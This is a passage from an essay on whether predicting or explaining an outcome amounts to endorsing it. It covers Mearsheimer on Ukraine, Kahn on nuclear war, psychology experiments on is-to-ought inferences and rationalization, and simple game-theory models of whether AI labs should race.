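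Unlike Waltz, Mearsheimer states that his theory is also advice. In the opening pages of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he says that offensive realism is mainly descriptive and explains how great powers have behaved and are likely to behave. He then adds, "But it is also a prescriptive theory." States should follow it, he writes, "because it outlines the best way to survive in a dangerous world" (quoted in Karkour 2026, *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*).

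Mearsheimer asks why states would need advice to do what the system already forces them to do, and answers that great powers sometimes act foolishly and suffer for it. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that only a "misguided" state would pass up a chance to dominate the system. Readers who take such sentences as recommendations are reading them correctly. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Misplaced Application of Offensive Realism in U.S. Grand Strategy* criticizes realists such as Mearsheimer for turning a theory that used to be "purely descriptive" into a political agenda, but he had called it prescriptive from the start.

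However, the recommendation is conditional on a state wanting to survive, and Mearsheimer does not claim that the resulting world is good. He calls it tragic because states that want only to be safe end up threatening one another. He also rejects some ruthless policies. According to Karkour, he calls what Athens did to Melos "morally bankrupt" and strategically unnecessary.

Critics can still dispute the condition. Slenzok argues in *What is wrong with Mearsheimer's offensive realism* that the whole theory rests on an unstated assumption that national survival is an absolute goal. This assumption is the bridging premise behind Mearsheimer's advice. Most people would agree that survival matters a great deal, but they might accept a slightly higher risk of defeat to avoid killing many foreigners. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner questions whether the United States would cease to exist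 if it let China dominate Asia. If it would survive, someone can accept Mearsheimer's premise about survival and still reject his advice to contain China.

Mearsheimer's book gave that advice from its first edition. "The Tragedy of Great Power Politics" (2002), a review of the book in the magazine *America*, reported both his forecast that the United States and China would become adversaries if China kept growing and his recommendation that the United States do everything it could to slow that growth.

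Mearsheimer opposed the invasion of Iraq. In September 2002, he and 32 other scholars, including Waltz, paid for an advertisement in *The New York Times* stating that war with Iraq was not in America's national interest. Early the next year, he and Stephen Walt argued in *Foreign Policy* that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein, as it had deterred the Soviet Union. His opposition shows that he does not favor war as such, or believe that whatever a great power does is wise. It does not show that he would oppose a cruel war that made his country safer, because the objection was mainly strategic.

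### Ukraine: explanation, prediction, blame and excuse

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Mearsheimer published "Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the crisis's main cause was the West's effort to pull Ukraine out of Russia's orbit, above all by enlarging NATO, and he recommended making Ukraine a neutral buffer. He also wrote that the "sad truth" about great-power politics is that "might often makes right". He meant that strong states usually get their way, and the word "sad" shows his regret and distinguishes the phrase from something the Athenian envoys might have said.

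Four days after Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the Russian Foreign Ministry promoted the article, as *The tragedy of John Mearsheimer* (Jacobson, 2023) recounts. The journalist Anne Applebaum accused Mearsheimer of giving the Kremlin its talking points. *Is America to blame for Russia's war in Ukraine* (2022), in *New York* magazine, made the most relevant accusation here, that realists like Mearsheimer often talk as though a great power's predictable actions were the same as its justified ones.

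Mearsheimer did several different things in his writing and interviews on Ukraine, and the accusation fits some of them better than others.

*Here's Why Mearsheimer's Realist Take is So Exasperating* (Pepinsky, 2022) quotes a *New Yorker* interview in which Mearsheimer explained Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He traced the trouble to April 2008, when NATO announced that Ukraine and Georgia would become members and Russia called this an existential threat. Such an explanation can be false without being immoral. The strategist Lawrence Freedman told Jacobson that Ukraine had not been about to join NATO, and that Mearsheimer ignored Russia's domestic politics and its colonial attitudes toward Ukraine. Drezner's *Why Do People Talk to Isaac Chotiner?* reports that experts on the region flatly contradicted Mearsheimer when he told a conference there was no evidence that Putin had imperial ambitions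 in Ukraine before the war.

Mearsheimer's explanation of the invasion does not follow from his own theory. Craig, drawing on Mearsheimer's colleague Paul Poast, notes that an offensive realist should see the invasion as a bid to dominate the region, regardless of what NATO did. Someone can therefore accept offensive realism and reject what Mearsheimer says about Ukraine.

His predictions had a mixed record. In 1993 he argued that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, so that Russia would not try to reconquer it. But in 2014 he dismissed the idea that Putin wanted the rest of Ukraine, saying that trying to subdue the country would be like swallowing a porcupine, and in early 2022 he was confident that Russia would not invade. "I was surprised," he told Jacobson. He said he had not realized how thoroughly the West had armed and trained Ukraine, and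 so had missed Russia's reason for attacking before Ukraine grew stronger. The failure counts against his explanation, because he had known about Russia's fear of NATO and had not expected it to lead to an invasion.

He also assigned blame, which goes beyond explanation. "Fault" normally implies that someone should have acted differently, and Mearsheimer thought Western leaders should have, because realists had warned them how Russia would react. Blaming them does not logically clear Putin, just as blaming a night watchman for falling asleep does not make the burglar less guilty. But Mearsheimer attributed Western policy to a liberal illusion that its leaders could have given up, and Russian policy to pressures that any great power would feel, so only the West seems to have had a choice. That is probably why Reason's *When Professors Do Foreign Policy* observes that blaming the West "seems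 to take responsibility out of Russia's hands". This contrast is also hard to square with his theory that great powers routinely expand when they can do so at little loss to themselves, which applies to the United States as much as to Russia.

It is harder to say whether Mearsheimer excused the invasion. When Jacobson asked him if it was a just war, he replied that it was a preventive war, which just war theory does not permit, but that Russian leaders thought it was just and that almost any leader would think the same when facing a threat to the country's survival. He first judged the war by a standard he did not say he shared, then made a claim about what leaders believe without adding that they would be wrong.

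His answer also assumes that the threat was real. *New York* magazine pointed out that Mearsheimer treats an independent Ukraine as an actual danger to Russia, not just one that Putin perceived, even though Russia's nuclear arsenal makes a Western invasion unthinkable. A factual claim like this can work as an excuse because nearly everyone accepts that a country may defend itself against a mortal danger. A person who says that Russia faced one comes close to excusing the war without making a moral claim. The best reply is to dispute the danger, since telling Mearsheimer that "is" does not imply "ought" would miss the point.

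Freedman also said that Mearsheimer seemed to find it reasonable to deny Ukraine the right to decide its own future. Mearsheimer had told *The New Yorker* that it would be wonderful "in an ideal world" if Ukrainians were free to choose their own political system and foreign policy. So he liked the idea of a free Ukraine but advised treating it as unattainable. Ukrainians had good reason to object to that advice even if his explanation was correct.

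The value behind the advice seems to have been fear of nuclear war. In 2022 Mearsheimer asked an interviewer to imagine a gun with 100 chambers and five bullets, then asked whether a 5 percent chance of death would be reassuring. Craig quotes this as evidence that Mearsheimer had drifted from his theory, under which one would expect the United States to try to defeat a rival decisively.

Poast defends realism by separating its analysis from its policy position. Karkour thinks this is too easy on Mearsheimer. He argues that the theory leaves governments so few options that Mearsheimer can only hope for the best, and that Mearsheimer makes existing policy look necessary by not exploring alternatives. Poast is right that bad policy advice does not refute an explanation. But Mearsheimer had said that his theory was prescriptive, so he invited people to judge it by its prescriptions as well.

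His manner has probably added to the suspicion. His website shows a painting of him as Machiavelli, a gift from students. He described Putin to Jacobson as a "first-class strategist", and he likes to tell audiences in China that it is good to be back among his people, meaning people who think like realists. None of this is approval of conquest, and a person can admire a strategist's skill while wanting him to lose. But listeners trying to guess what someone values will notice whom he praises.

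### Does anarchy make power politics necessary?

Mearsheimer told Jacobson that two states could both be content with what they have and still compete, because neither can know what the other intends. He still held this view in 2026, when he wrote that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, India's World).

Alexander Wendt had challenged that step in a 1992 article, "Anarchy Is What States Make of It". He accepted that there is no world government but denied that self-help follows from this alone. He imagined two parties meeting for the first time, with no history and no ruler over them. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it means and responds, and the first adjusts its own guess. If the early exchanges are threatening, each learns to treat the other as an enemy, but if they are friendly, each may come to see the other's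 safety as compatible with its own, or even as part of it. Wendt thought that if aliens visited, we would wait to see what they did rather than assume they were about to attack. In a later article he noted that Americans worried less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones, a difference that power alone cannot explain.

Wendt did not think that states could just decide to trust one another. He granted that a single aggressive state can force its neighbors to arm, and that once governments have learned to expect the worst, the habit is hard to break. Mearsheimer would reply that friendly gestures are easy to make and intentions can change, so a cautious government will keep its weapons. This argument is strong where a mistake could be fatal, but France and Germany, which fought three wars in 70 years, now hardly plan for war with each other.

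This dispute is about facts, and Wendt did not need to accuse anyone of liking power politics, but it does affect how realist arguments sound. If competition is a law of nature, a realist is only describing it. But if governments sustain competition through what they do and expect, teaching them to expect it may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Robert Cox and other critical theorists have gone further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that Waltz's kind of realism legitimates the status quo by presenting one historical arrangement as permanent. Like the Sociobiology Study Group's charge against Wilson, this criticism is about the theory's effects.

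Graham Allison of Harvard made a weaker claim than Mearsheimer, and people have still read it as a claim that war is fated. In *Destined for War* (2017), he popularized the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta drove the two into war, or made war "inevitable" in one popular translation. Allison's team counted 16 such rivalries in the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

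Allison denied that war between the United States and China was fated. He cited the four peaceful cases as proof that countries can escape the trap, and devoted a chapter to what governments could learn from them. In the subtitle, he asks whether America and China can escape, but the main title is *Destined for War*, and the word "trap" suggests something that has already closed. Watching America's *Is Tragedy the Only Path When It Comes to Politics*, a translated commentary, calls the trap "unavoidable".

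Historians and political scientists have criticized Allison's count, which depends heavily on which rivalries he included and which powers he judged to be rising. The historian Arthur Waldron argued that the trap does not exist even in Thucydides, because Sparta had been reluctant to fight. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think the greater danger comes from powers that have stopped rising and expect to decline. The pattern also changed over time. The only two cases that began after the invention of nuclear weapons, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany in Europe, both stayed peaceful. Two cases prove little, but a rate of 12 wars in 16 rivalries, drawn mostly from before nuclear weapons, is a poor guide to the odds today. A critic could make all these points while agreeing that Allison wanted peace.

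### Kahn and the "moral tract on mass murder"

Herman Kahn, a military strategist at RAND, met a harsher form of the same reaction. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he tried to work out what a nuclear war would do and how to make one less likely and less deadly. A famous table in the book lists "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes, from 2 million dead and an economic recovery taking one year to 160 million dead and a recovery taking a century. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He concluded that in many of these cases most would not, and that they and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives.

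The mathematician James Newman reviewed the book in *Scientific American* in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it", and accused Kahn of also explaining how to get away with it and justify it. Newman wondered whether Kahn existed, because he found it hard to believe that anyone could think like that.

The table doesn't imply that a nuclear war would be acceptable. Saying that 20 million deaths are better than 40 million is a value judgment, but almost everybody shares it, and doctors planning for an epidemic make it routinely. Kahn also described a "doomsday machine", a computer-controlled device that would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He did so to argue that nobody should build one. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the machine famous and ridiculed the kind of man who would discuss it calmly.

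But Kahn didn't only estimate casualties. He wanted the United States to build fallout shelters, partly to save lives and partly to make credible its threat to strike first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. A government that expects most of its people to survive can make such a threat more convincingly, but it may also be more willing to carry it out, and its enemy may attack before the shelters are ready. Newman was wrong to treat Kahn as an advocate of mass murder, but readers could reasonably be appalled that Kahn recommended a policy under which his country would, in some circumstances, start a nuclear war.

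Kahn offered *Scientific American* an article in reply, but the editor turned it down. Kahn expanded his answer into a book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), in which he recalled that forced prostitution had persisted in Victorian England partly because respectable people would not discuss it. He asked those who disliked his "icy rationality" whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". This is a good defense of studying nuclear war, and of doing it without displays of grief, but it does not help determine whether shelters would make war more likely, since a calm analyst could be as wrong about that as anybody else.

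## Why do people hear approval in a description, and does "inevitable" strengthen it?

The critics who thought Wilson, Carr and Kahn approved of what they described were mostly writers and scholars with strong views. Psychologists have run experiments on how other people respond to descriptions and explanations, though usually of milder things than nuclear war. None of these experiments used an argument about AI risk, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

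Someone who hears that AI-run firms will outcompete other firms might decide that the change is good. They might instead keep their own opinion but conclude that the speaker thinks it is good. Or they might dislike the change as much as before but blame companies less for going along with it. People often confuse these three responses, though any one can occur without the others. For example, a listener who decides that a forecaster is looking forward to an AI takeover may well oppose it more strongly as a result.

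Blaming someone less is also different from approving of what they did. Pleasants (2021) explains in *Excuse and justification* that justifying an act means showing that it was not wrong, as when a killing turns out to be self-defense. Excusing it means granting that it was wrong but blaming the person less, because they had little choice or did not know better. A company that skips safety tests because its rivals do might have a partial excuse, but it would still have done something wrong.

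### From "common" to "good"

People often think that whatever is common is also as it should be. *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) traces this partly to how people explain things. When we try to explain a custom, the facts that come to mind first are usually about the things involved, and we think of history or circumstances later, if at all. If someone asks why people give roses on Valentine's Day, the obvious answer is that roses are beautiful. That answer makes the custom seem natural and hard to imagine otherwise, so it is easy to conclude that people should give roses. A better answer is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries, which makes the custom look like an accident of trade.

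Tworek and Cimpian use the term "inherence bias" for the preference for explaining things by their inherent features, such as the beauty of roses. In five studies of 629 people, they tested whether this bias is connected to judgments about what ought to be.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 adults | Measured inherence bias, and asked whether common habits such as eating pizza were good or as they should be | People with more inherence bias approved more (correlation 0.30) |
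| 2 | 112 adults | Asked about common customs and also rare ones, such as giving sweaters on Valentine's Day | Inherence bias went with approval of common customs but not rare ones |
| 3 | 80 children aged 4 to 7 | Asked similar questions about familiar facts, such as money being green | Children with more inherence bias approved more (correlation 0.45) |
| 4 | 267 adults | Had about half of them first read explanations of other customs that pointed to outside causes | That group approved less of common habits (5.45 against 5.78 on a nine-point scale) |
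| 5 | 48 children aged 4 to 7 | Explained some facts by the nature of the things involved and others by history | Children approved less of the facts explained by history (0.66 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1) |

The adults in Study 1 read short factual passages in the style of press releases. After one passage stated that 94 percent of Americans eat pizza, the researchers asked, among other questions, whether so many should. Inherence bias had a correlation of 0.30 with people's answers, which remained after the researchers adjusted for education, reasoning ability, political views and belief that the world is just. But a correlation of that size means inherence bias accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the answers.

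Study 2 checked whether the result came from people who agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests. If that were the only cause, the same people would also have approved of giving sweaters. Tworek and Cimpian publicly registered a plan to repeat the study with 168 new participants, and they found the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in another version, where the common customs were less common and the rare ones less rare.

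Only Studies 4 and 5 can show that explanations affect approval, because the researchers changed the explanations only in those two studies. In Study 4, they used a fake questionnaire full of statements, for example that books and money are rectangular purely by historical accident. The questionnaire lowered approval by a third of a point, a small effect, and both groups' averages stayed above the middle of the scale. It also seems to have made people more suspicious of the first explanation they think of, so their lower approval may partly reflect a more skeptical mood.

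Study 5 was more precise, because the children judged the same facts that the researchers had explained. For example, they heard either that brides wear white because white is really bright, or that an important queen wore white and everyone copied her. Those who heard about the queen were more willing to say that people could change the custom, and this willingness accounted for part of the drop in approval. So a sense that things have to be this way seems to be one link between "is" and "ought".

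These findings concern what listeners themselves approve of, and Tworek and Cimpian did not ask whether the person who wrote about pizza favored it. They also chose harmless existing customs, and people may be much less ready to see good in a prediction that frightens them. If the result extends to AI, people should approve more of AI running companies when they read "AI will run companies because it is smarter" than when they read "AI will run companies because the law lets firms compete that way", since only the second sentence points to something that could have been different.

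### From a cause to an "ought"

People also get an "ought" from statements about what causes what. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, give the example of a traveler named Sue who is worried about malaria. When people read that Sue will be in less danger if she takes certain pills, they tend to infer that she should take them. On the researchers' account, people reason in four steps, mostly without noticing:

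1. Avoiding malaria is good.
2. Taking the pills will cause Sue to avoid malaria.
3. So taking the pills is good.
4. So Sue should take the pills.

If people then learn that the pills are fakes made of sugar, they withdraw the conclusion, because sugar pills have no effect. Quintelier and Zijlstra defended this kind of defeasible reasoning. It is not a fallacy, since the listener has supplied a bridging premise that nearly everyone would accept, that malaria is bad.

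A listener can apply the same steps to the sentence "Firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not." Winning in the market is good for a firm, letting AI decide would cause the firm to win, so the firm should let AI decide. The listener only has to take the firm's point of view to hear the sentence as advice. But Elqayam and colleagues say the conclusion normally matches the value of the outcome, so people who expect an action to have a bad result will infer that nobody should take it. Someone who thinks about what happens to everyone else when AI makes all the decisions will therefore reach the opposite conclusion. This suggests that a forecast is most likely to sound like advice when it mentions who will win, as Hendrycks's example of leaders gambling on AI weapons does.

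In two experiments, Elqayam and colleagues compared this reasoning with moral judgments. In one story, an anthropologist named Ben lives with a religious sect whose diet is giving its members scurvy. He could persuade them to eat more fruit, but that would offend their beliefs. The researchers found that facts that stopped people from inferring that someone like Ben should act also made acting seem less morally right. The same facts had little effect on how right people thought it was to respect the sect's beliefs, which is more a matter of duty than of results. A listener who thinks people have a duty to govern themselves may likewise be unmoved by the benefits of handing decisions to AI.

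Participants in these experiments judged what a character in a story should do. Nobody asked them what the storyteller wanted, so the results do not show that people would attribute the "ought" to the person who made the causal claim.

### Does explaining cruelty seem to condone it?

The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought nobody should try to understand what happened there, because "to understand is almost to justify". The historian Christopher Browning disagreed. He studied German policemen who massacred Jewish civilians in Poland, attributed much of what they did to social pressure, and insisted that explaining is not excusing.

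Miller, Gordon and Buddie (1999), in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*, tested the worry in three exploratory studies. Some participants read a situational explanation of harmful behavior, which attributed it to the perpetrators' circumstances. Others read a dispositional explanation of the same behavior, which attributed it to the perpetrators' character. Those who read the situational explanation thought the researcher who offered it was more forgiving of the perpetrators, but according to Pleasants, they did not become more forgiving themselves.

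This experiment offers the best reason of all of them to separate what listeners believe from what they think the speaker believes. It also fits the disputes over sociobiology, in which critics said that Thornhill and Palmer were excusing rapists but had not started to excuse rapists themselves after reading the book.

The participants may have guessed right about the researcher. Miller wrote in 2016 that "the partial exoneration of perpetrators" is a direct implication of explaining behavior by circumstances. So Miller and Browning could explain a massacre in much the same way and disagree about how much to blame the killers, and a reader who saw only the explanation could not tell which of them wrote it.

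Participants who had to come up with their own explanation before judging the perpetrators did become more lenient. *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* reports a similar result from an experiment with 324 students, in which those who had to explain a corporation's use of child labor condemned it less than those who only read about it. The effect may come more from defending someone than from thinking about causes, because people who offered justifications, excuses or apologies for a company condoned its behavior more than people who denied the accusation. Still, explaining why AI companies race may affect the people who write the explanations more than it affects their readers.

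Pleasants thinks the evidence on readers is limited because people in an experiment have only a few minutes to absorb a theory. He teaches a university course on the Holocaust and estimates that about half of his students find situational explanations the most convincing. Those students tend to be more forgiving of perpetrators, and he has the impression that some became more forgiving because of what they learned. This is one teacher's impression, and students who were already inclined to forgive may have preferred situational explanations for that reason. But if he is right, a listener could reject a speaker's apparent leniency at first and gradually come to share it.

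An experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) suggests that people infer a speaker's attitude too readily from what is said and pay too little attention to why the person is speaking. Macmillan's *Attributions* describes how participants read an essay praising Fidel Castro and judged that its writer had a fairly favorable opinion of him, even when they knew that the writer had not been free to choose a side. An AI forecaster may likewise be answering a question that a reporter chose, and listeners may not allow for that. But the essay praised Castro, whereas a forecast need not say anything favorable about the outcome, so the experiment leaves open whether people hear praise where there is none.

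### Evolution, blame and the possibility of change

Critics of *A Natural History of Rape* also feared that evolutionary explanations would lead men to excuse sex crimes. *Do Scientific Theories Affect Men's Evaluations of Sex Crimes?* (Dar-Nimrod, Heine and colleagues, 2011) tested this at the University of British Columbia. In the first study, 56 men read one of three articles, presented as part of a reading comprehension test. One attributed men's greater interest in casual sex to evolution, another attributed it to inequality between men and women, and the third was about overweight pets. The men then set bail, between $50 and $1,000, for a man caught trying to hire a prostitute.

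| Article | Average bail (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Evolution | 301 |
| Inequality | 462 |
| Overweight pets | 267 |

The evolutionary article did not make the men more lenient than the one about pets, but the article about inequality made them harsher. The second study, with 67 men, used explanations of rape, one based on Thornhill and Palmer's book, followed by a story about a man who raped a woman on a date. The results were similar. Men who had read the social explanation judged the rapist more harshly and recommended a longer prison sentence. They also thought men have more control over their sexual urges, which statistically accounted for part of their harsher judgment.

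This is weak evidence against the critics' fear, because with about 20 men in each group, the studies could have missed an effect that mattered. In the bail study, the standard errors imply that the evolutionary article, compared with the article about pets, could plausibly have lowered bail by as much as about $110 or raised it by as much as about $180. In the second study, men rated men's self-control slightly lower after the evolutionary article than after an unrelated one (4.21 against 4.60), though this could easily be chance.

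Dar-Nimrod and colleagues suggest another reason for caution: men may already assume that male sexual behavior is biological. An article saying so would then not change their judgments, even if the belief makes them lenient. This would also explain why the social explanation had an effect. The researchers point out that they tested only a few articles, mostly on students, and measured the reaction immediately. They also did not ask whether the men thought the writers were excusing anyone.

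Explanations can affect blame in other settings. Dar-Nimrod and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by John Monterosso and others, in which people read about crimes such as murder. Participants blamed the criminal more and wanted a heavier punishment when the stated cause was a history of abuse than when it was an inherited biological condition. Nobody chooses either cause, so the difference seems to lie in how much control people think each one leaves the criminal.

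*Biology, Society, or Choice* (Nettle, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2023) looked more directly at what people infer from different explanations. In one of its four experiments, 335 British adults read about a behavior, such as homicide or teenage parenthood, and 12 possible explanations of it. They rated what would follow if each explanation were true, including whether the behavior could change easily and whether it was "inevitable". Explanations based on genes, hormones or evolutionary advantage made the behavior seem harder to change than explanations based on choice or motivation, which made it seem easy to change.

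These inferences are often wrong. Hormone levels can change within hours, and a behavior that evolved because it was useful in one setting may disappear in another. Participants also thought a behavior caused by culture would be about as hard to change as one caused by genes, although they held society responsible for it rather than the individual.

In another experiment with 720 people, some participants read that scientists had discovered a biological cause of the behavior. Compared with people who read no explanation, they had more faith in drugs and other biological treatments, and less in education, better jobs or political reform. Psychological and social explanations had no such effects, perhaps because people already assumed them. Nettle and colleagues think that listeners ask themselves why a speaker chose one explanation over others. Listeners may reason that if political reform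 would help, the speaker would have talked about politics.

Nettle and colleagues' results suggest how an audience could misunderstand Hendrycks without thinking that he likes what he predicts. He explains the future of AI by natural selection and then recommends regulation and international cooperation, but some listeners may take "natural selection" to mean that such measures would be useless. Nettle and colleagues did not measure approval, however, and their experiments were about human behavior. People may not think of evolving software as biological at all.

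### What happens when an outcome seems certain

Psychologists have given two opposite accounts of how people respond to losing a freedom. One is that people rationalize, coming to like an outcome because they expect to be stuck with it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost's 2002 work on people's liking for a likely election winner belongs to this tradition. The other is that people resist, and want the freedom more because someone is taking it away. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that the response depends on whether the loss is certain.

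In one study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group read nothing more, another read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would lower them if most officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students who read that the change was certain liked it more than those in the first group did. Students who read that it was only likely tended to like it less than the first group, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects were stronger among students who drove a lot, and neither appeared among those who rarely drove.

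A simpler explanation was that a law certain to pass sounds like one that everybody considers sensible. So in a second study, 258 Americans read about a plan to ban phone use while driving, either in the United States or in India. A ban that is certain to pass sounds equally sensible in both countries, but only the American one would apply to the participants. When the ban was certain to pass, participants who read about the American ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than participants who read about the Indian ban did. When the American ban might still fail, they said that it mattered more. It made no difference whether the chance of failure was described as "quite small" or "reasonable".

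Calling an outcome "inevitable" could have the opposite effect from calling it "very likely". A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance that people will lose control of important decisions might make listeners value that control more, while one who says nothing can stop it might help them accept losing it. The evidence for this is thin, because the studies had only about 25 to 30 people in each group and were about traffic laws. Listeners also have more reason to believe a government announcing its own law than a commentator predicting the future.

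Laurin and colleagues add that some changes might be too sudden or repellent for anyone to rationalize, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Human extinction is presumably another. People seem more likely to rationalize a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, with better medicine along the way, though even then they may only dislike it less. The AI developer whom Teslo interviewed expected a handover but still did not want one.

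Attention seems to matter too. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too preoccupied to think about it. A warning about AI draws attention to what people would lose. This evidence suggests that people would find it easier to rationalize handing control to AI when companies present it as a convenience than when a critic describes it as a loss of control.

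People also rationalize more once a change has happened. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin reports three field studies of changes people already knew were coming, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and a targeted smoking ban in Ontario. Opinions became more favorable as soon as the change took effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin describes this as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it". Opinions shifted so quickly that people are unlikely to have simply tried living with the bans and found them harmless. But field studies cannot randomly assign people to live under a ban, so something else happening at the same time could have contributed.

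The size of the shift also depends on the issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, a later article from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that Americans became more supportive of abortion rights within a year of *Roe v. Wade*, but that their views on same-sex marriage shifted less when the Supreme Court legalized it. If attitudes to AI follow the pattern of the field studies, approval would rise most after governments and companies had handed decisions over to AI, and less in response to forecasts of the handover.

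All of these studies measured people's own opinions of the change. Laurin and her colleagues did not test whether a person who calls an outcome inevitable seems to want it. Nettle and colleagues' account of how listeners reason gives some reason to expect that the person would. Someone who dreads an outcome usually keeps looking for ways to prevent it, so a listener may wonder why a speaker says there are none. The listener could also conclude that the speaker has given up.

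The word "inevitable" might also reduce blame. The men in Dar-Nimrod's second study judged a rapist more harshly when they thought that men can control themselves, and many people accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no company could have avoided handing its decisions to AI, it is hard to blame one for doing so. But the handover can be inevitable for an industry while each firm in it still has a choice, since a firm could refuse and go bankrupt. That may be too much to ask of a firm, which is a reason to excuse it for not refusing.

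A related word, "necessary", can turn an explanation into a justification. In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued that every society has economic inequality because no developed society could function without the incentives that inequality provides. A critic accused them of justifying inequality, and Davis replied that they had only explained it. Pleasants considers this reply naive or disingenuous. He argues that an institution is justified if people really cannot have a tolerable life without it, so anyone who shows that it is necessary also shows that it is justified.

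Pleasants's argument works for things people need, but not for everything that is bound to happen. A forecaster who says companies will "necessarily" hand decisions to AI probably means that competition will leave them no alternative. But a listener could take the word to mean that society needs the handover. That listener would then be right to hear a defense of it, even though the forecaster didn't intend one.

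## When is the audience right to hear a recommendation?

A forecaster who calls a change necessary may end up defending it by accident. Other speakers deliberately recommend what they predict, but listeners may have to infer the recommendation from a table of incentives or a claim that nobody could have prevented the outcome. Some speakers say plainly that they welcome AI successors, and some companies are building the systems they warn about.

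### When a prediction is also advice

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two AI labs must each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers below measure how good each result is for each lab, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B holds | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B holds, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding. Racing is better for Lab A either way, and the same is true for Lab B. A forecaster who assumes that each lab does what is best for itself will therefore predict that both race. A consultant to Lab A will make the same two comparisons and advise it to race.

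Anyone who says "rational labs will race" is also telling labs to race, at least those that want what the payoffs measure. The prediction becomes advice if a lab ought to get the best result it can for itself, which is roughly what "rational" means here. Mearsheimer could call his theory both descriptive and prescriptive for the same reason.

That advice is incomplete, though. Each lab gets 2 if both race and 3 if both hold, so a consultant working for the two together would tell them to sign a binding agreement, with penalties large enough to make racing a losing choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who uses it to argue that a lab must race, without mentioning the agreement, leaves out the advice that would help both labs most. The table also has no payoffs for anyone outside the labs.

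Nor does it include any danger from racing. Suppose each lab that races costs both labs L, because it makes a disaster more likely. A lab that races alone then gets 4 − L and the other gets 1 − L, while two labs that race get 2 − 2L each. Against a lab that holds, racing pays if 4 − L > 3. Against a lab that races, it pays if 2 − 2L > 1 − L. Both conditions come down to L < 1. With L = 1.5, the results are:

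| | Lab B holds | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **Lab A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

A lab now does better by holding, even if it is sure its rival will race. Two people who agree about everything except whether L is 0.5 or 1.5 will make opposite predictions and give opposite advice.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022) used similar games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to argue that AI is not clearly an arms race. In hers, a player spends 1 unit to build and takes 10 units from a rival that has not built. If there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything whether one player builds or both do, the expected loss is 1 unit for a lone builder, 6 each for two builders, and 10 for a player who holds back while the other builds. Each player's best choice is to copy the other. If we vary the probability but keep her other numbers, building alone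 beats mutual restraint only when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, but building when the rival builds beats holding back as long as the chance is below 90 percent.

The range in between exists because a second builder adds no danger in Grace's game. In the two-lab example, each lab that races adds its own L, so a rival's decision to race gives a lab no extra reason to race. A lab that says it must race because its rival is racing is therefore assuming that its own work adds little danger, which may be false.

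*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm of a disaster, and q the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lab that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, so if its rival isn't building, it does better not to build either when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Above the threshold, neither lab would want to break an agreement not to build as long as it was sure the other was keeping it, though checking that would be the hard part.

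Grace also built a more detailed model. In one version, a lab does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though its rival is racing as fast as it can and an AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The lab gives up any chance of winning, but its safety work still helps the rival's project, half as effectively as it would help the lab's own, and the lab values a safer win by the rival more than an unsafe win of its own. Grace admits that such models are crude and that plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the answer. That uncertainty is enough for her argument against people who think a lab should obviously race.

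The answer also depends on whose values go into W. A reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that for the person in charge, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune may care a great deal. Racing could then be rational for them while leaving everyone else worse off.

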